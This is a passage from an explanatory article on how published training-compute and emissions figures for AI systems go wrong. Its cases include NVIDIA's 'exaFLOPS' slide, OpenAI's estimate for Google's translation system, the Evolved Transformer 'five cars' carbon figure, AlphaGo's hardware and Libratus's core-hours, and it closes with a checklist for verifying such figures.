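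The count is probably about 30 per cent too high. Each of the network's seven main layers processes the recording both forwards and backwards in time. OpenAI counted four blocks of 1,280 × 1,280 parameters per layer, two for each direction. But in the design that Amodei and colleagues describe, both directions share the block that handles input from the layer below, so there are only three. With two more blocks for the remaining layers, as in OpenAI's count, the network has

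1,280² × (7 × 3 + 2) ≈ 38 million parameters,

exactly the number in Baidu's paper. OpenAI doubled its own count to represent a larger version of the network. Doing the same here gives 75 million multiply-adds per step and a total of 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP, or 20 exaFLOP, as on the slide. The correction also lowers the utilization implied by the count from 61 per cent to 47, close to the 50 per cent that Baidu reported.

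Deep Speech 2 was a family of models, so no single total fits all of them. Amodei and colleagues trained each model on 8 or 16 GPUs and reported training times of three to five days. At their speed of about 3 TFLOP/s per GPU, the total ranges from about 6 exaFLOP (6 × 10^18 FLOP) for three days on 8 GPUs to about 20 exaFLOP for five days on 16. The slide's figure of 300 million parameters is harder to explain, because with OpenAI's number of time steps, a network of that size would take nearly 80 exaFLOP to train, not 20.

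### What happens if a total becomes a speed

The slide after NVIDIA's comparison gives the speed of Summit, a US supercomputer then in development, as "200+ PetaFlops". A reader who took the 100 ExaFLOPS for a speed too would conclude that Google's translation system needed 500 Summits. As a total, 100 exaFLOP is the amount of computation one Summit would do in a little over eight minutes at 200 petaFLOP/s.

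Summit was faster at less precise arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Is Building Its Own AI Supercomputer* predicted it would deliver up to three "ExaFLOPS of AI performance", and NVIDIA's *An Engineer Recalls How AI Broke the Exascale Barrier* reports that researchers reached 2.36 exaflops. Even that record is about a fortieth of 100 exaFLOP/s. NVIDIA has therefore used the word "exaflops" for both a speed and a total.

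The damage is greatest when someone multiplies the supposed speed by the training time. The result is too high by the number of seconds in the run, which is 86,400 for each day. For Deep Speech 2, with five days of training, the mistake gives

20 × 10^18 × 432,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP,

more than 40 times the best estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Google's translation system trained for six days on public data, so the same mistake would give it 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of Grok 4's total. Taking a speed for a total causes an equally large error in the other direction.

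OpenAI's appendix shows how easily the two get mixed up in writing. Its hardware estimate for AlexNet reads, with the labels removed,

2 × (1.58 × 10^-3 PF) × 5.5 × 0.33 = 500 PF.

On the left side of the line, "PF" means petaFLOP per second and the time is in days, while on the right "PF" means petaFLOP, so the line is missing a factor of 86,400, the number of seconds in a day. OpenAI did the conversion correctly, but a reader who copies the "500 PF" has to guess whether it is a rate or a total.

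No published article seems to contain this mistake about a system from 2017. The documented cases come from online discussions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The comments on *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quote a message from the chat server of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. The person who wrote the message had read that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops" and that training GPT-3 took about 10^23. The person concluded that GPT-3 had used ten million times as much compute as the brain, and wondered why human-level AI hadn't arrived.

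The brain figure is a speed and the GPT-3 figure is a total, so dividing the total by the speed gives a time, ten million seconds or about 116 days. By these numbers, GPT-3's training took as much computation as a brain performs in about four months. Eighteen years of childhood, the period Carey used, would come to about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 57 times GPT-3's total. Comparing the two figures directly makes GPT-3's training seem to far exceed a childhood's worth of computation, when it falls well short.

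A second LessWrong post, *Is it a coincidence that GPT-3 requires roughly the same*, also compared GPT-3 with a simulated brain. A reader replied that it seemed to mix totals for AI with speeds for the brain. The post estimated that training GPT-3 in one second would take about 10^30 FLOPS. Over one second, the speed and the total are the same number, so the estimate should have been about 10^23.

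The first post proposed writing FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s for the speed, and dropping "FLOPs". Some commenters doubted this was worth the trouble. One had rarely seen the abbreviation cause confusion and expected people to keep adding an "s" for the plural, especially in speech. Another replied that people don't add one to other units' abbreviations, and write "5 m" for five metres. A commenter who had published training-compute data said that readers often mistook the totals for speeds, but thought the abbreviation was only part of the problem, because many people didn't understand what the data measured. That seems right, because writing "7 exaFLOP to train" would have made NVIDIA's slide clear, but whoever wrote the EleutherAI message would still have needed to know that a brain estimate is a speed.

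### Several models called Google Neural Machine Translation

The slide's third row has a different problem. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network design that Google trained many times, for different languages and on different data. Google trained it on two public collections of sentence pairs, 36 million English–French and 5 million English–German, and on its own collections, which were a hundred to a thousand times larger. For the public tests, Google also refined the trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good translations, and combined eight models into one system.

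Published compute figures cover several of these versions, as well as a later model with a different design.

| Version | Training compute in FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, public data | 2.3 × 10^19 | Vaswani and colleagues |
| English–French, public data | 1.4 × 10^20 | Vaswani and colleagues |
| English–French, eight models combined | 1.1 × 10^21 | Vaswani and colleagues |
| Production model, Google's own data | 6.8 × 10^21 | OpenAI |
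| Mixture-of-experts model, English–French | 1.2 × 10^20 | Vaswani and colleagues |
| "Google Neural Machine Translation" | 1.0 × 10^20 | NVIDIA's slide |

The slide's 8.7 billion parameters belong to the mixture-of-experts model that Shazeer and colleagues published in January 2017, which uses only a few of its experts for each word. They list Google's earlier system at 278 million parameters. The compute figure doesn't show which model NVIDIA meant, because the estimates for both are close to 10^20.

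This mix-up produces most of the "explosion" in the slide's heading. The slide's parameter counts rise 145-fold from ResNet to the translation system, but they would rise less than fivefold with the correct figure of 278 million for the system named on the slide. The model with 8.7 billion parameters does less arithmetic per word than its predecessor, so it is a poor example of networks becoming more demanding.

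Wu and colleagues' best English–French score, 41.16 on a standard measure of translation quality, came from eight models working together. Pairing this score with the compute for a single model understates the compute required by a factor of eight.

### Where the nearly seventyfold gap comes from

OpenAI's figure is 68 times the slide's. Most of the gap comes from one guess, which is easiest to see by starting from the English–French model on public data. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs by an assumed speed and the training time. Their inputs appear to be

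96 K80s × 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 518,400 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

The estimate uses a training time of six days. But Vaswani and colleagues label the result as the version with reinforcement learning, and Wu and colleagues report that this step took about three more days. The estimate probably omits those days because Shazeer and colleagues list six days both with and without reinforcement learning.

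OpenAI counted nine days of training, including the refinement. It assumed the same speed as Vaswani and colleagues, 2.8 TFLOP/s, which is 33 per cent of 8.5 TFLOP/s. Up to this point, OpenAI's calculation gives 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, only 1.5 times their figure.

OpenAI then multiplied by about 32 to get from the public data to the production model. It reasoned that Google had 100 to 1,000 times as much data of its own but would go through it once instead of ten times, so training would process 10 to 100 times as many examples. The geometric mean of 10 and 100 is √(10 × 100) ≈ 32. The whole gap is therefore

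1.4 × 1.5 × 32 × 1.03 ≈ 68.

The 1.4 is the difference between the slide's figure and Vaswani and colleagues' figure. The 1.03 comes from OpenAI's printed result, which is slightly higher than the result calculated from its inputs.

Wu and colleagues write that they typically trained for more steps on production data, which gives some support for a longer production run. But they didn't use reinforcement learning in those experiments, so OpenAI should have started from six days rather than nine. That change alone lowers OpenAI's estimate to 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

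A table in the paper by Shazeer and colleagues is stronger evidence against the factor of 32. It gives six days on 96 K80s for Google's system on the company's own English–French data, the same as on the public data. The six-day figure is unlikely to be a copying error, because Shazeer and colleagues also use it in the text, where they point out that the mixture-of-experts model, trained for one day on 64 GPUs, beat the older system after a sixth of the training time.

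OpenAI's assumptions also imply about 285 days of training on the same 96 GPUs (nine days times 32), while Wu and colleagues conclude that their methods can train a leading translation model "in roughly a week". A six-day run on a collection 100 to 1,000 times as large would have ended long before using all of it. OpenAI seems to have wrongly assumed that Google used all the data it had.

Google may have used more GPUs for the model it deployed, or trained it for longer, than for the version in Shazeer and colleagues' comparison. Without evidence of that, about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP is a better hardware estimate for one production model than OpenAI's figure of 6.8 × 10^21. OpenAI's figure is also too high to be a reasonable total for several languages. Wu and colleagues report production results for six translation directions, and six models at 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP each would total 8.4 × 10^20, about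 an eighth of OpenAI's figure.

This gap is also larger than the usual error ranges. Even if 6.8 × 10^21 is given the range Epoch AI uses for "Speculative" records, a factor of 30 either way, the lower bound is 2.3 × 10^20, which is still above the estimate from six days of training.

### Whether 1.4 × 10^20 is itself too high

Both hardware estimates assume a speed of 2.8 TFLOP/s, which is also the peak of a single K80 chip at its normal setting. If Google's "96 K80s" were single chips, the estimates assume they ran at full speed.

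Operation counts suggest that they were slower. Shazeer and colleagues give 214 million multiply-adds per word for Google's system, and Wu and colleagues describe 2 million training steps with 128 sentence pairs each. Assuming 30 words or word pieces per sentence, training took

214 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 10^6 × 128 × 30 ≈ 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP,

a fourteenth of the hardware estimate. The count depends on what a step is, however. Google trained with 12 copies of the network running at once. If each copy took 2 million steps, the total is 1.2 × 10^20 and nearly matches the hardware estimate, but then the model went through the public data about 85 times. With 2 million steps altogether, it did so about seven times, which is closer to the ten that OpenAI assumed.

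Another run also points to a lower speed. Shazeer and colleagues report that a single Google model for twelve language pairs processed about 3 billion sentence pairs in 21 days on 96 K20 GPUs. If we again assume 30 words per sentence, each GPU averaged roughly 0.7 TFLOP/s. At that speed, six days on 96 GPUs would total 3 × 10^19 FLOP. This is only a rough guide because the K20 is a different chip. Still, the English–French model may well have taken several times less compute than Vaswani and colleagues estimated.

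The choice of figure matters most for comparisons with the Transformer, which replaced this design. Vaswani and colleagues' estimates put Google's earlier English–French model at 6 times the compute of the Transformer (Big), while OpenAI's put the production model at almost 900 times. The extra factor of about 150 comes from the guessed factor of 32 for how much data Google used, the three days of reinforcement learning and OpenAI's much lower figure for the Transformer. Anyone who used OpenAI's two figures to measure progress in translation methods would credit the Transformer with a reduction in compute that comes mostly from the guess about data.

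## Separating the cost of a search from the cost of one model

Compute is even harder to estimate for a neural architecture search than for Google's translation system, because the search trains thousands of different networks to find one good design, and a single compute figure may cover all of them.

In such a search, a program proposes a design, a computer trains the network and measures how well it works, and the program uses the score to decide what to try next. For the 2016 search with 12,800 candidates, OpenAI assumed 10 billion multiply-adds per image and 50 passes through 50,000 images, so one network took

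10 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 50,000 images × 50 epochs = 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP.

The total for all 12,800 networks is 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 22 petaflop/s-days, which is the lower of OpenAI's two figures for the search (the other is 31). The search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, which averages 42 GPU-hours per network.

The whole search therefore took about 180 times as much compute as training ResNet, while an average candidate took a seventieth as much as ResNet. Google needed the larger amount to find the design. Training the design again takes roughly the smaller amount, or somewhat more, because searches often train their candidates for less time than a finished model. Treating the search's 22 petaflop/s-days as the compute for one network would overstate that network's compute by a factor of up to 12,800.

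### The search behind the Evolved Transformer

The best-documented case of this mistake began with a search that Google ran in December 2018. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes the search, which used a method modelled on evolution to look for a better version of the 2017 Transformer. The program kept a population of 100 designs, initially seeded with the Transformer itself. It picked 30 designs at random, took the best as a parent and randomly changed some of its features to make a child. After training and scoring the child, it picked another 30 designs and replaced the worst of them with the child.

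To save compute, the program set hurdles instead of training every child to the end. Each child first trained for 60,000 steps, or parameter updates. Once the program had enough scores to set a hurdle, only children that beat the average got another 60,000 steps, and the best of those got 120,000 more. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never passed the first hurdle. The search took 979 million steps in total, compared with 3.6 billion if every candidate had trained for the full 240,000. After the search, So and colleagues trained the top 20 designs for 300,000 steps each and named the best one the Evolved Transformer.

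The 979 million steps equal 3,263 complete training runs of 300,000 steps, but each step took much less compute than a training step of the Transformer (Big). The candidates were about the size of the smaller "base" Transformer, which has some 60 million parameters, while the Transformer (Big) has 213 million. Each candidate also trained on a single second-generation TPU with 4,096 tokens per step, an eighth of what the Transformer (Big) processed per step on its eight GPUs.

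### How 284 tonnes became 3.2

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, wanted to show language researchers how much energy and money their models used. They ran several models for up to a day each, measured the power, and multiplied it by the training times in the original papers. For Google's search, they calculated

979 million steps ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours = 274,120 hours

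on eight P100 GPUs, and then

274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 × 0.954 ≈ 626,000 pounds.

The computer, including its eight GPUs, draws 1.515 kilowatts. The factor of 1.58 adds cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and 0.954 is the pounds of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of average US electricity. The result is 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that also covers other greenhouse gases. Strubell and colleagues put a car's lifetime emissions, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds (about 57 tonnes), so the search appeared to have emitted as much as five cars.

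The mistake is in the 84 hours, the time the Transformer (Big) took to train on eight P100s. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues, who included all three of the researchers behind the search, redid the calculation. Each candidate needed one chip instead of eight. The base Transformer took 12 hours for 100,000 steps, or 0.43 seconds per step, versus 1.01 seconds for the larger model. These two corrections reduce the estimate by a factor of 8 × 2.33 ≈ 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes.

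That would have been the search's footprint on P100s in an average US data centre. Google ran the search on its own chips in its own data centre in Georgia, which reduces the estimate further.

| | In the 284-tonne estimate | In the actual search | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per candidate | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Time per step on P100s | 1.01 seconds | 0.43 seconds | 2.33 |
| Chip, compared by energy for the same work | P100 | second TPU | 3.27 |
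| Data-centre overhead | 58% | 10% | 1.44 |
| CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour | 0.433 kg | 0.431 kg | 1.00 |
| Total emissions | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | 88 |

The electricity in Georgia was no cleaner than the US average, so nearly all of the last factor of five comes from a more efficient chip and data center.

A second row in Strubell and colleagues' table could have exposed the error. It lists the search at 32,623 hours on a single TPU, almost exactly the 32,633 hours in Google's later correction. That row used the right training time, 10 hours for a base-size model, and only the conversion to GPUs was wrong. The GPU row comes to 2.19 million GPU-hours, which would mean that one TPU did the work of 67 P100s. By Google's measurements, the TPU was four to five times as fast as a P100. Strubell and colleagues had to base the emissions on the GPU row because Google hadn't published how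 much power its TPUs used.

### Whether the correction holds up

The correction came from the company whose emissions were in question, so it deserves a check from outside. The rule of six for language models needs only details that So and colleagues had published in 2019:

6 × 64 million parameters × 4,096 tokens × 979 million steps ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Patterson and colleagues give 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, based on the measured speed of the chips. The rule also came out well below their measured total for the Transformer (Big), so a twofold gap is not surprising. The 284-tonne estimate, by contrast, treats the search as 3,263 complete runs of the Transformer (Big). At 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per run, the total would be 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 18 times Google's figure and 34 times the outside check, so Google was right about the size of the search.

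The "actual" figure from Patterson and colleagues is still partly a reconstruction. Its 32,633 hours match the time needed for 979 million steps at 10 hours per 300,000 steps, so they appear to come from that calculation and not from a log of chip use. Patterson and colleagues list 200 chips running for 6.8 days, while So and colleagues report 270 workers, each normally with one chip. The same total compute spread over 270 chips would have taken about five days.

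The information Strubell and colleagues needed in 2019 was scattered through So and colleagues' paper and hard to piece together, as Patterson and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the candidates was in the description of the search method, the number of tokens per step was in a passage about datasets, and the number of steps was in the results. Patterson and colleagues explain the error as a misunderstanding about a "proxy task", a smaller job that stands in for the full one during a search. They use the term for the smaller network and batch. But So and colleagues had written that they couldn't find an adequate proxy task and searched directly on the full translation task. They meant shortcuts such as using less data, but an outsider could easily have concluded that the candidates were full size.

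### From the search to a single model

The next mistake was to treat the emissions from the search as those from training the model it found. The summary table by Strubell and colleagues may have encouraged this. Under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", it lists emissions of 192 pounds for the Transformer (Big) and, on the next line, 626,155 pounds "w/ neural architecture search". Only the first number, which is 87 kilograms, is for training one model.

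That number was too low. Patterson and colleagues calculated 136 kilograms for the same model on P100s with average US electricity. They measured 296 watts per chip, including its share of the computer's power, while Strubell and colleagues assumed 189 watts after measuring a different GPU. The higher wattage would have raised the estimate for the search from 284 tonnes to about 445, so this error partly offset the larger one.

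*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examines how much the field's progress had depended on compute. It gives training times for AlexNet and two later image-recognition networks, then describes the Evolved Transformer as a translation system that used more than 2 million GPU-hours and "cost millions of dollars to run". The GPU-hours figure is the mistaken estimate for the search, which ran on TPUs. The word "run" adds to the confusion because it could refer to using the finished system.

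*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) lists the paper that gave the 284-tonne estimate among those that confused the two costs. It reports that training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer, which translates as well as the Transformer (Big), takes 120 TPU-hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms of CO2 equivalent. The 284-tonne estimate is about 120,000 times as large.

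The "millions of dollars" also came from the GPU row, where Strubell and colleagues estimated $0.9 million to $3.2 million for the search. Their TPU row lists $44,000 to $147,000, and they used the upper end in the text. Even the TPU figures are probably about four times too high. The bottom of the range works out at $1.35 per hour, while Google's $40 for 120 chip-hours is 33 cents per hour. Strubell and colleagues seem to have charged each chip at the price of a board of four, as Huang did for AlphaGo Zero.

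### How much of the 120,000 is compute

The factor of 120,000 applies to emissions, and it would be wrong to carry it over to compute. Strubell and colleagues didn't publish a number of operations, but their assumptions imply the 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP calculated above. One medium-sized Evolved Transformer takes 1.03 × 10^19 FLOP. A reader who took the supposed cost of the search for the cost of this model would overstate its compute by a factor of

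5.3 × 10^22 ÷ 1.03 × 10^19 ≈ 5,100.

The rest of the gap, a factor of about 23, has to do with energy and how cleanly the power stations produced it.

| Part of the gap | Factor |
|---|---|
| Taking the search for one model | 283 |
| Overestimating the compute for the search | 18 |
| Assuming more energy per operation | 4.3 |
| Assuming more carbon per kilowatt-hour | 5.4 |
| All four multiplied | about 118,000 |

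The second factor is 18 here, slightly below the 18.7 in the correction, because this table compares operations instead of hours on P100s.

The last factor depends on how clean energy is counted. The 2.4 kilograms are for a model trained in Google's data centre in Iowa, and they exclude emissions offset by clean energy that Google had bought on the same local grid for the same hours. Without that subtraction, the model's emissions are 14.3 kilograms, and the gap shrinks from 120,000 times to about 20,000 times. The subtraction made no difference to the search in Georgia, so by Google's figures the search emitted 1,347 times as much as training one model, though it took only 283 times as much compute.

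The same amount of compute can produce very different emissions. Training the Transformer (Big) takes 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP wherever it is done. In the 2021 figures, this emits 136 kilograms on P100s with average US electricity and 3.2 kilograms on TPUs in Iowa, a 42-fold difference. To estimate compute from emissions, one would need to know the chip, the data center and the source of the electricity.

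Energy isn't proportional to operations either. Fetching data from a chip's main memory can take about 6,000 times as much energy as one operation on 16-bit numbers, so a network that does more arithmetic can still use less energy if it fetches less data. In 2022, Patterson and colleagues reported that machine learning accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of all floating-point operations at Google but only 10 to 15 per cent of its energy use.

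### What the corrected figure leaves out

Google's 3.2 tonnes cover only the main search. Before starting it, So and colleagues had compared six ways of searching and tried each one three times. These 18 trial searches took up to 446 million steps each, or about 8 billion altogether, eight times as many as the main search. If a step took as much compute as in the main search, all the searches together needed

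2.9 × 10^21 × (8.0 + 0.98) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is about half of the 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP implied by the 2019 estimate. That estimate was therefore, by accident, much closer to the compute used to develop the Evolved Transformer than the correction suggests. With the same chips and electricity as the main search, the emissions would be about 29 tonnes, still only a tenth of the 284 tonnes estimated in 2019.

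Strubell and colleagues had better evidence about development compute from their own project. They went through the logs for a language-analysis model they had published in 2018 and found that they had run 4,789 training jobs over about six months, using 239,942 GPU-hours. Training one model took 120 GPU-hours, so development took about 2,000 times as much hardware time as one final run. Reporting only the final run would understate the project's compute by that factor.

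The ratio of search compute to final training compute is usually much lower for large models. Patterson and colleagues point out that repeating a run that takes a month is impractical, so developers probably experiment on smaller versions. They also mention one automated search that used about as much compute as the final training. Because ratios range from about 1 to 2,000, there is no standard multiplier for estimating a whole project's compute from its final run.

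A search can also save more energy than it uses, because developers can reuse the design it finds. Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the Evolved Transformer had saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in the training of Meena, a Google chatbot, which is 15 times the emissions of the main search. That estimate may be too high, because the new design used only 25 per cent less energy than the old one on the translation task. At that rate, training Meena would have emitted 128 tonnes with the old design instead of 96, a saving of 32 tonnes. This would still have offset the emissions of the main search and all 18 trials.

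With small models, it takes far more training runs to save the energy that the search used. Training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer on TPUs took 30 kilowatt-hours, 10 fewer than the Transformer (Big). The main search used 7,500, so saving that much would take 750 such runs. The 2022 paper says a search is a net gain for the environment if developers train the resulting model "more than a few times", but by these numbers that is true only of large models. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, expects thousands of applications to reuse a design found this way, which would be enough even for small models.

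### How "five cars" spread

By 2022, more than 1,000 papers had cited Strubell and colleagues on the emissions of AI models, by Google's count. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces how the earlier paper's five-cars estimate reached the public. The original paper was for language researchers, who could be expected to know that a search differs from an ordinary training run. Then one of its authors posted a table with the estimate on Twitter, where many people shared it. Forbes and MIT Technology Review reported it, the latter under a headline that attributed the emissions to training "a single AI model".

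The claim lasted much longer than the model it was based on. In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues collected 100 news articles from a Google News search for "ChatGPT energy consumption", and nine of them repeated the claim that training a large language model emits as much as five cars. Luccioni and colleagues blame readers for applying an estimate about one search to AI training in general. In their account of the claim, they don't mention that the estimate for the search was itself 88 times too high. Google's account is also incomplete, because it leaves out the trial searches.

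"Five cars" is too high for some AI models and too low for others. The smallest figure for a single model in the 2019 paper was 26 pounds, or 12 kilograms. Luccioni and colleagues list 8,930 tonnes for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, 31 times the five-cars figure. They also cite 11,390 tonnes for Meta's whole Llama 3 family and 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma family. Those two totals each cover several models, so quoting either for a single model would again overstate that model's emissions.

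These larger numbers are also evidence against Google's 2022 forecast that total emissions from training would level off and then shrink if developers adopted the best practices. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that the impacts were still growing despite measures to reduce carbon. It also warns that replacing hardware often to save electricity adds to the impact of manufacturing it. Neither the 284-tonne figure nor the 3.2-tonne figure includes manufacturing.

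Outsiders now have even less information than Strubell and colleagues did. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released since 2010. The share whose developers reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10 per cent in 2022. By early 2025, the developers of most new models published neither those figures nor enough detail for anyone else to estimate them.

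## Checking a quoted figure and recording it

Most people see a compute figure in a news story, on a slide or in a database, several steps away from whoever worked it out. A few minutes of checking can catch most errors of a factor of ten or more. The quickest checks come first, since there is no point in recalculating a figure that describes a different machine.

1. Find the first source. Follow the citations back to the developer's own paper or statement, and compare its date with the event it supposedly describes.
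2. Write out the unit in words, such as "operations in total" or "operations per second". NVIDIA's "100 ExaFLOPS" for Google's translation system was a total that looked like a speed.
3. State which run the figure covers and whether it is training, inference or development compute. Reporters took the four chips AlphaGo Zero played on for its training hardware, and the "five cars" estimate was for a search, not for training one model.
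4. Estimate the total by counting operations, and again from chips and time. If the results differ by more than a factor of about three, look for a misread number before blaming utilization.
5. Work out a ceiling by multiplying the number of chips the developer could have had by the peak speed of the fastest chip then available and by the training time. No real run can exceed it.
6. Convert the total into money and electricity. In 2018, 10^20 FLOP cost about $1,600 on Google's rented TPUs, or took about 1,200 kilowatt-hours on P100 GPUs. A total of 10^25 FLOP for a system of that time would therefore mean a bill of about $160 million.
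7. Compare the figure with similar systems from the same period. This can expose a figure that is too low, which would pass the ceiling test.
8. Record a range, the reason for its width and the source of each input.

### Which AlphaGo had 280 GPUs

Published sources give two different descriptions of the hardware AlphaGo used to beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Business Insider gave 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The Economist's *Showdown* (2016), published during the match, gave 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* lists both and adds that Google also mentioned using TPUs.

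Both pairs of numbers appear in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo. *Nature* accepted it on 5 January 2016, two months before the Seoul match, so it can't be a source for what DeepMind used there. AlphaGo used 176 GPUs against Fan Hui. The setup with 280 GPUs was the largest in a test of how much extra hardware improved AlphaGo's play, and The Economist probably took its numbers from that test.

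Both GPU counts are wrong for the match against Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo played on 48 TPUs, as Silver and colleagues reported in 2017.

| Hardware | What DeepMind used it for |
|---|---|
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | playing on a single machine |
| 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | playing Fan Hui |
| 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | playing in a hardware test |
| 48 TPUs | playing Lee Sedol |
| 50 GPUs | training the 2015 version |

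The Economist used its figure in an argument, citing Miles Brundage, an AI researcher who thought AlphaGo was far ahead of other programs at least partly because of its more powerful hardware. But the test with 280 GPUs is weak evidence for this. That version had 60 per cent more chips than the 176-GPU version but was rated only 28 points higher. It won 53 per cent of the games between the two, with a margin of error from 39 to 67 per cent, so it may not have been stronger at all. Hardware did matter further down the scale, where going from 8 GPUs to 176 added 250 points. But even with one GPU, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs.

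Wikipedia also says AlphaGo used about the same computing power against Lee Sedol as against Fan Hui. This looks doubtful when the chips' peak speeds are compared. Silver, Huang and colleagues don't name the GPUs used against Fan Hui, but at 5.0 TFLOP/s, Epoch AI's average for 2015, 176 of them could perform 8.7 × 10^14 operations per second. The 48 first-generation TPUs used against Lee Sedol could perform 4.4 × 10^15, five times as many, though on 8-bit whole numbers. The real gap was probably smaller, because those TPUs averaged less than a quarter of their peak speed on Google's own networks.

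### Estimating AlphaGo's training compute

None of the playing hardware is any use for estimating how much compute it took to train AlphaGo. Silver, Huang and colleagues used 50 GPUs for training, which had three stages:

- A "policy network" learned to predict human moves, which took about three weeks.
- The policy network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself for a day.
- A "value network" learned to predict the winner from a position, which took a week.

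Both networks consist mostly of layers with 192 filters of 3 by 3 points, and one evaluation takes about 2.8 × 10^9 FLOP. The policy network had 340 million updates with 16 positions each, so the first stage took

2.8 × 10^9 × 3 × 16 × 340 × 10^6 ≈ 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

The same method gives 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP for training the value network. The network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Each move in those games took one forward pass and no search. If the games averaged 200 moves, they took another 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. The day of self-play adds about 0.2 × 10^19, which brings the total to 8 × 10^19 FLOP.

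The hardware estimate for the 29 days is higher:

50 × 5.0 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 2.5 million seconds × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP

The paper doesn't give the hardware used for the 30 million games, so they may have run on other machines. Without the games, the operation count is 6.1 × 10^19 FLOP, about a third of the hardware estimate.

A misread number could explain a gap of this size. With 16 positions in each of the 340 million updates, the GPUs ran at about 10 per cent of their peak during the first stage, or 0.50 TFLOP/s each. With one position per update, they would have run at 0.6 per cent, which is hard to believe. Silver, Huang and colleagues also report that one evaluation of the policy network took 4.8 milliseconds, which works out at 0.58 TFLOP/s. The close match is partly luck, because GPUs usually work faster on batches than on single positions. But it suggests that the assumed utilization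 of a third was too high, and that the operation count is the better estimate. Epoch AI mentions a forecasting report that assumed 10 per cent for projects that don't put much effort into optimization.

The count also passes the other checks. The K80 was among the fastest cards available, and 50 of them at peak speed could have performed 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 29 days. The count is about eight times that of ResNet, another large image-style network from 2015. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run took about 2,500 times the count, mainly because the program searched before every move of its training games.

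Treating the 176 GPUs that played Fan Hui as the training hardware would make the estimate 3.5 times too high, and using the 280 from The Economist would make it 5.6 times too high. These errors are much smaller than the factor of about 250 for AlphaGo Zero's chips, and they go in the opposite direction because the 2015 version used more GPUs to play than to train.

### Libratus and its core-hours

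Libratus is a poker program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2017 it beat four professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with no cap on bets. The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. Libratus ran on Bridges, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, and its compute figures are in core-hours (one processor core working for an hour).

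| Figure | Source | What it seems to cover |
|---|---|---|
| about 15 million core-hours | Sandholm, quoted by TOP500 | building the program |
| 15 million "computing hours" | a news story of February 2017 | work before the match |
| 19 million core-hours | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | calculating the strategy |
| about 25 million core-hours | Communications of the ACM | computation during play and at night |
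| "tens of millions of hours of CPU time" | Fortune | not specified |

The first of these figures is the best sourced. TOP500 attributes it to Sandholm, who led the project and described his team as "pushing on the supercomputing like crazy". Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon AI Ups the Ante in 20-Day Poker Fest* (2017) gave the same number as the match began, and noted that Libratus would use more during the tournament. On the same day, Fortune (2017) gave a vaguer figure, "tens of millions".

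*How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) changed the unit to "computing hours". The standard computers in Bridges had 28 cores each, so anyone who took a computing hour to mean an hour on one computer would overestimate the total by a factor of 28.

The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center has published two totals for Libratus. *PSC System Powers Libratus, and More* gives 19 million core-hours for calculating the strategy, while the later *Life Isn't Chess—Times Six* gives around 15 million over two months, plus 50 of Bridges' computers for playing. Playing can't explain the difference of about 4 million, because those 50 computers would have used only 0.7 million core-hours even if they had run day and night for the whole match.

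But Libratus also did other work during the match. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe three parts of the program. The first calculated a "blueprint" strategy in advance by playing simulated games against itself. The second worked out a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand during play. The third extended the blueprint to cover bet sizes the professionals had been using. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, this third part fixed the top three weaknesses every night. This nightly work could account for the extra 4 million core-hours, which would have kept about 8,300 cores busy for 20 days. But the explanation is uncertain, because the centre mentions the nightly work separately from its 19 million core-hours.

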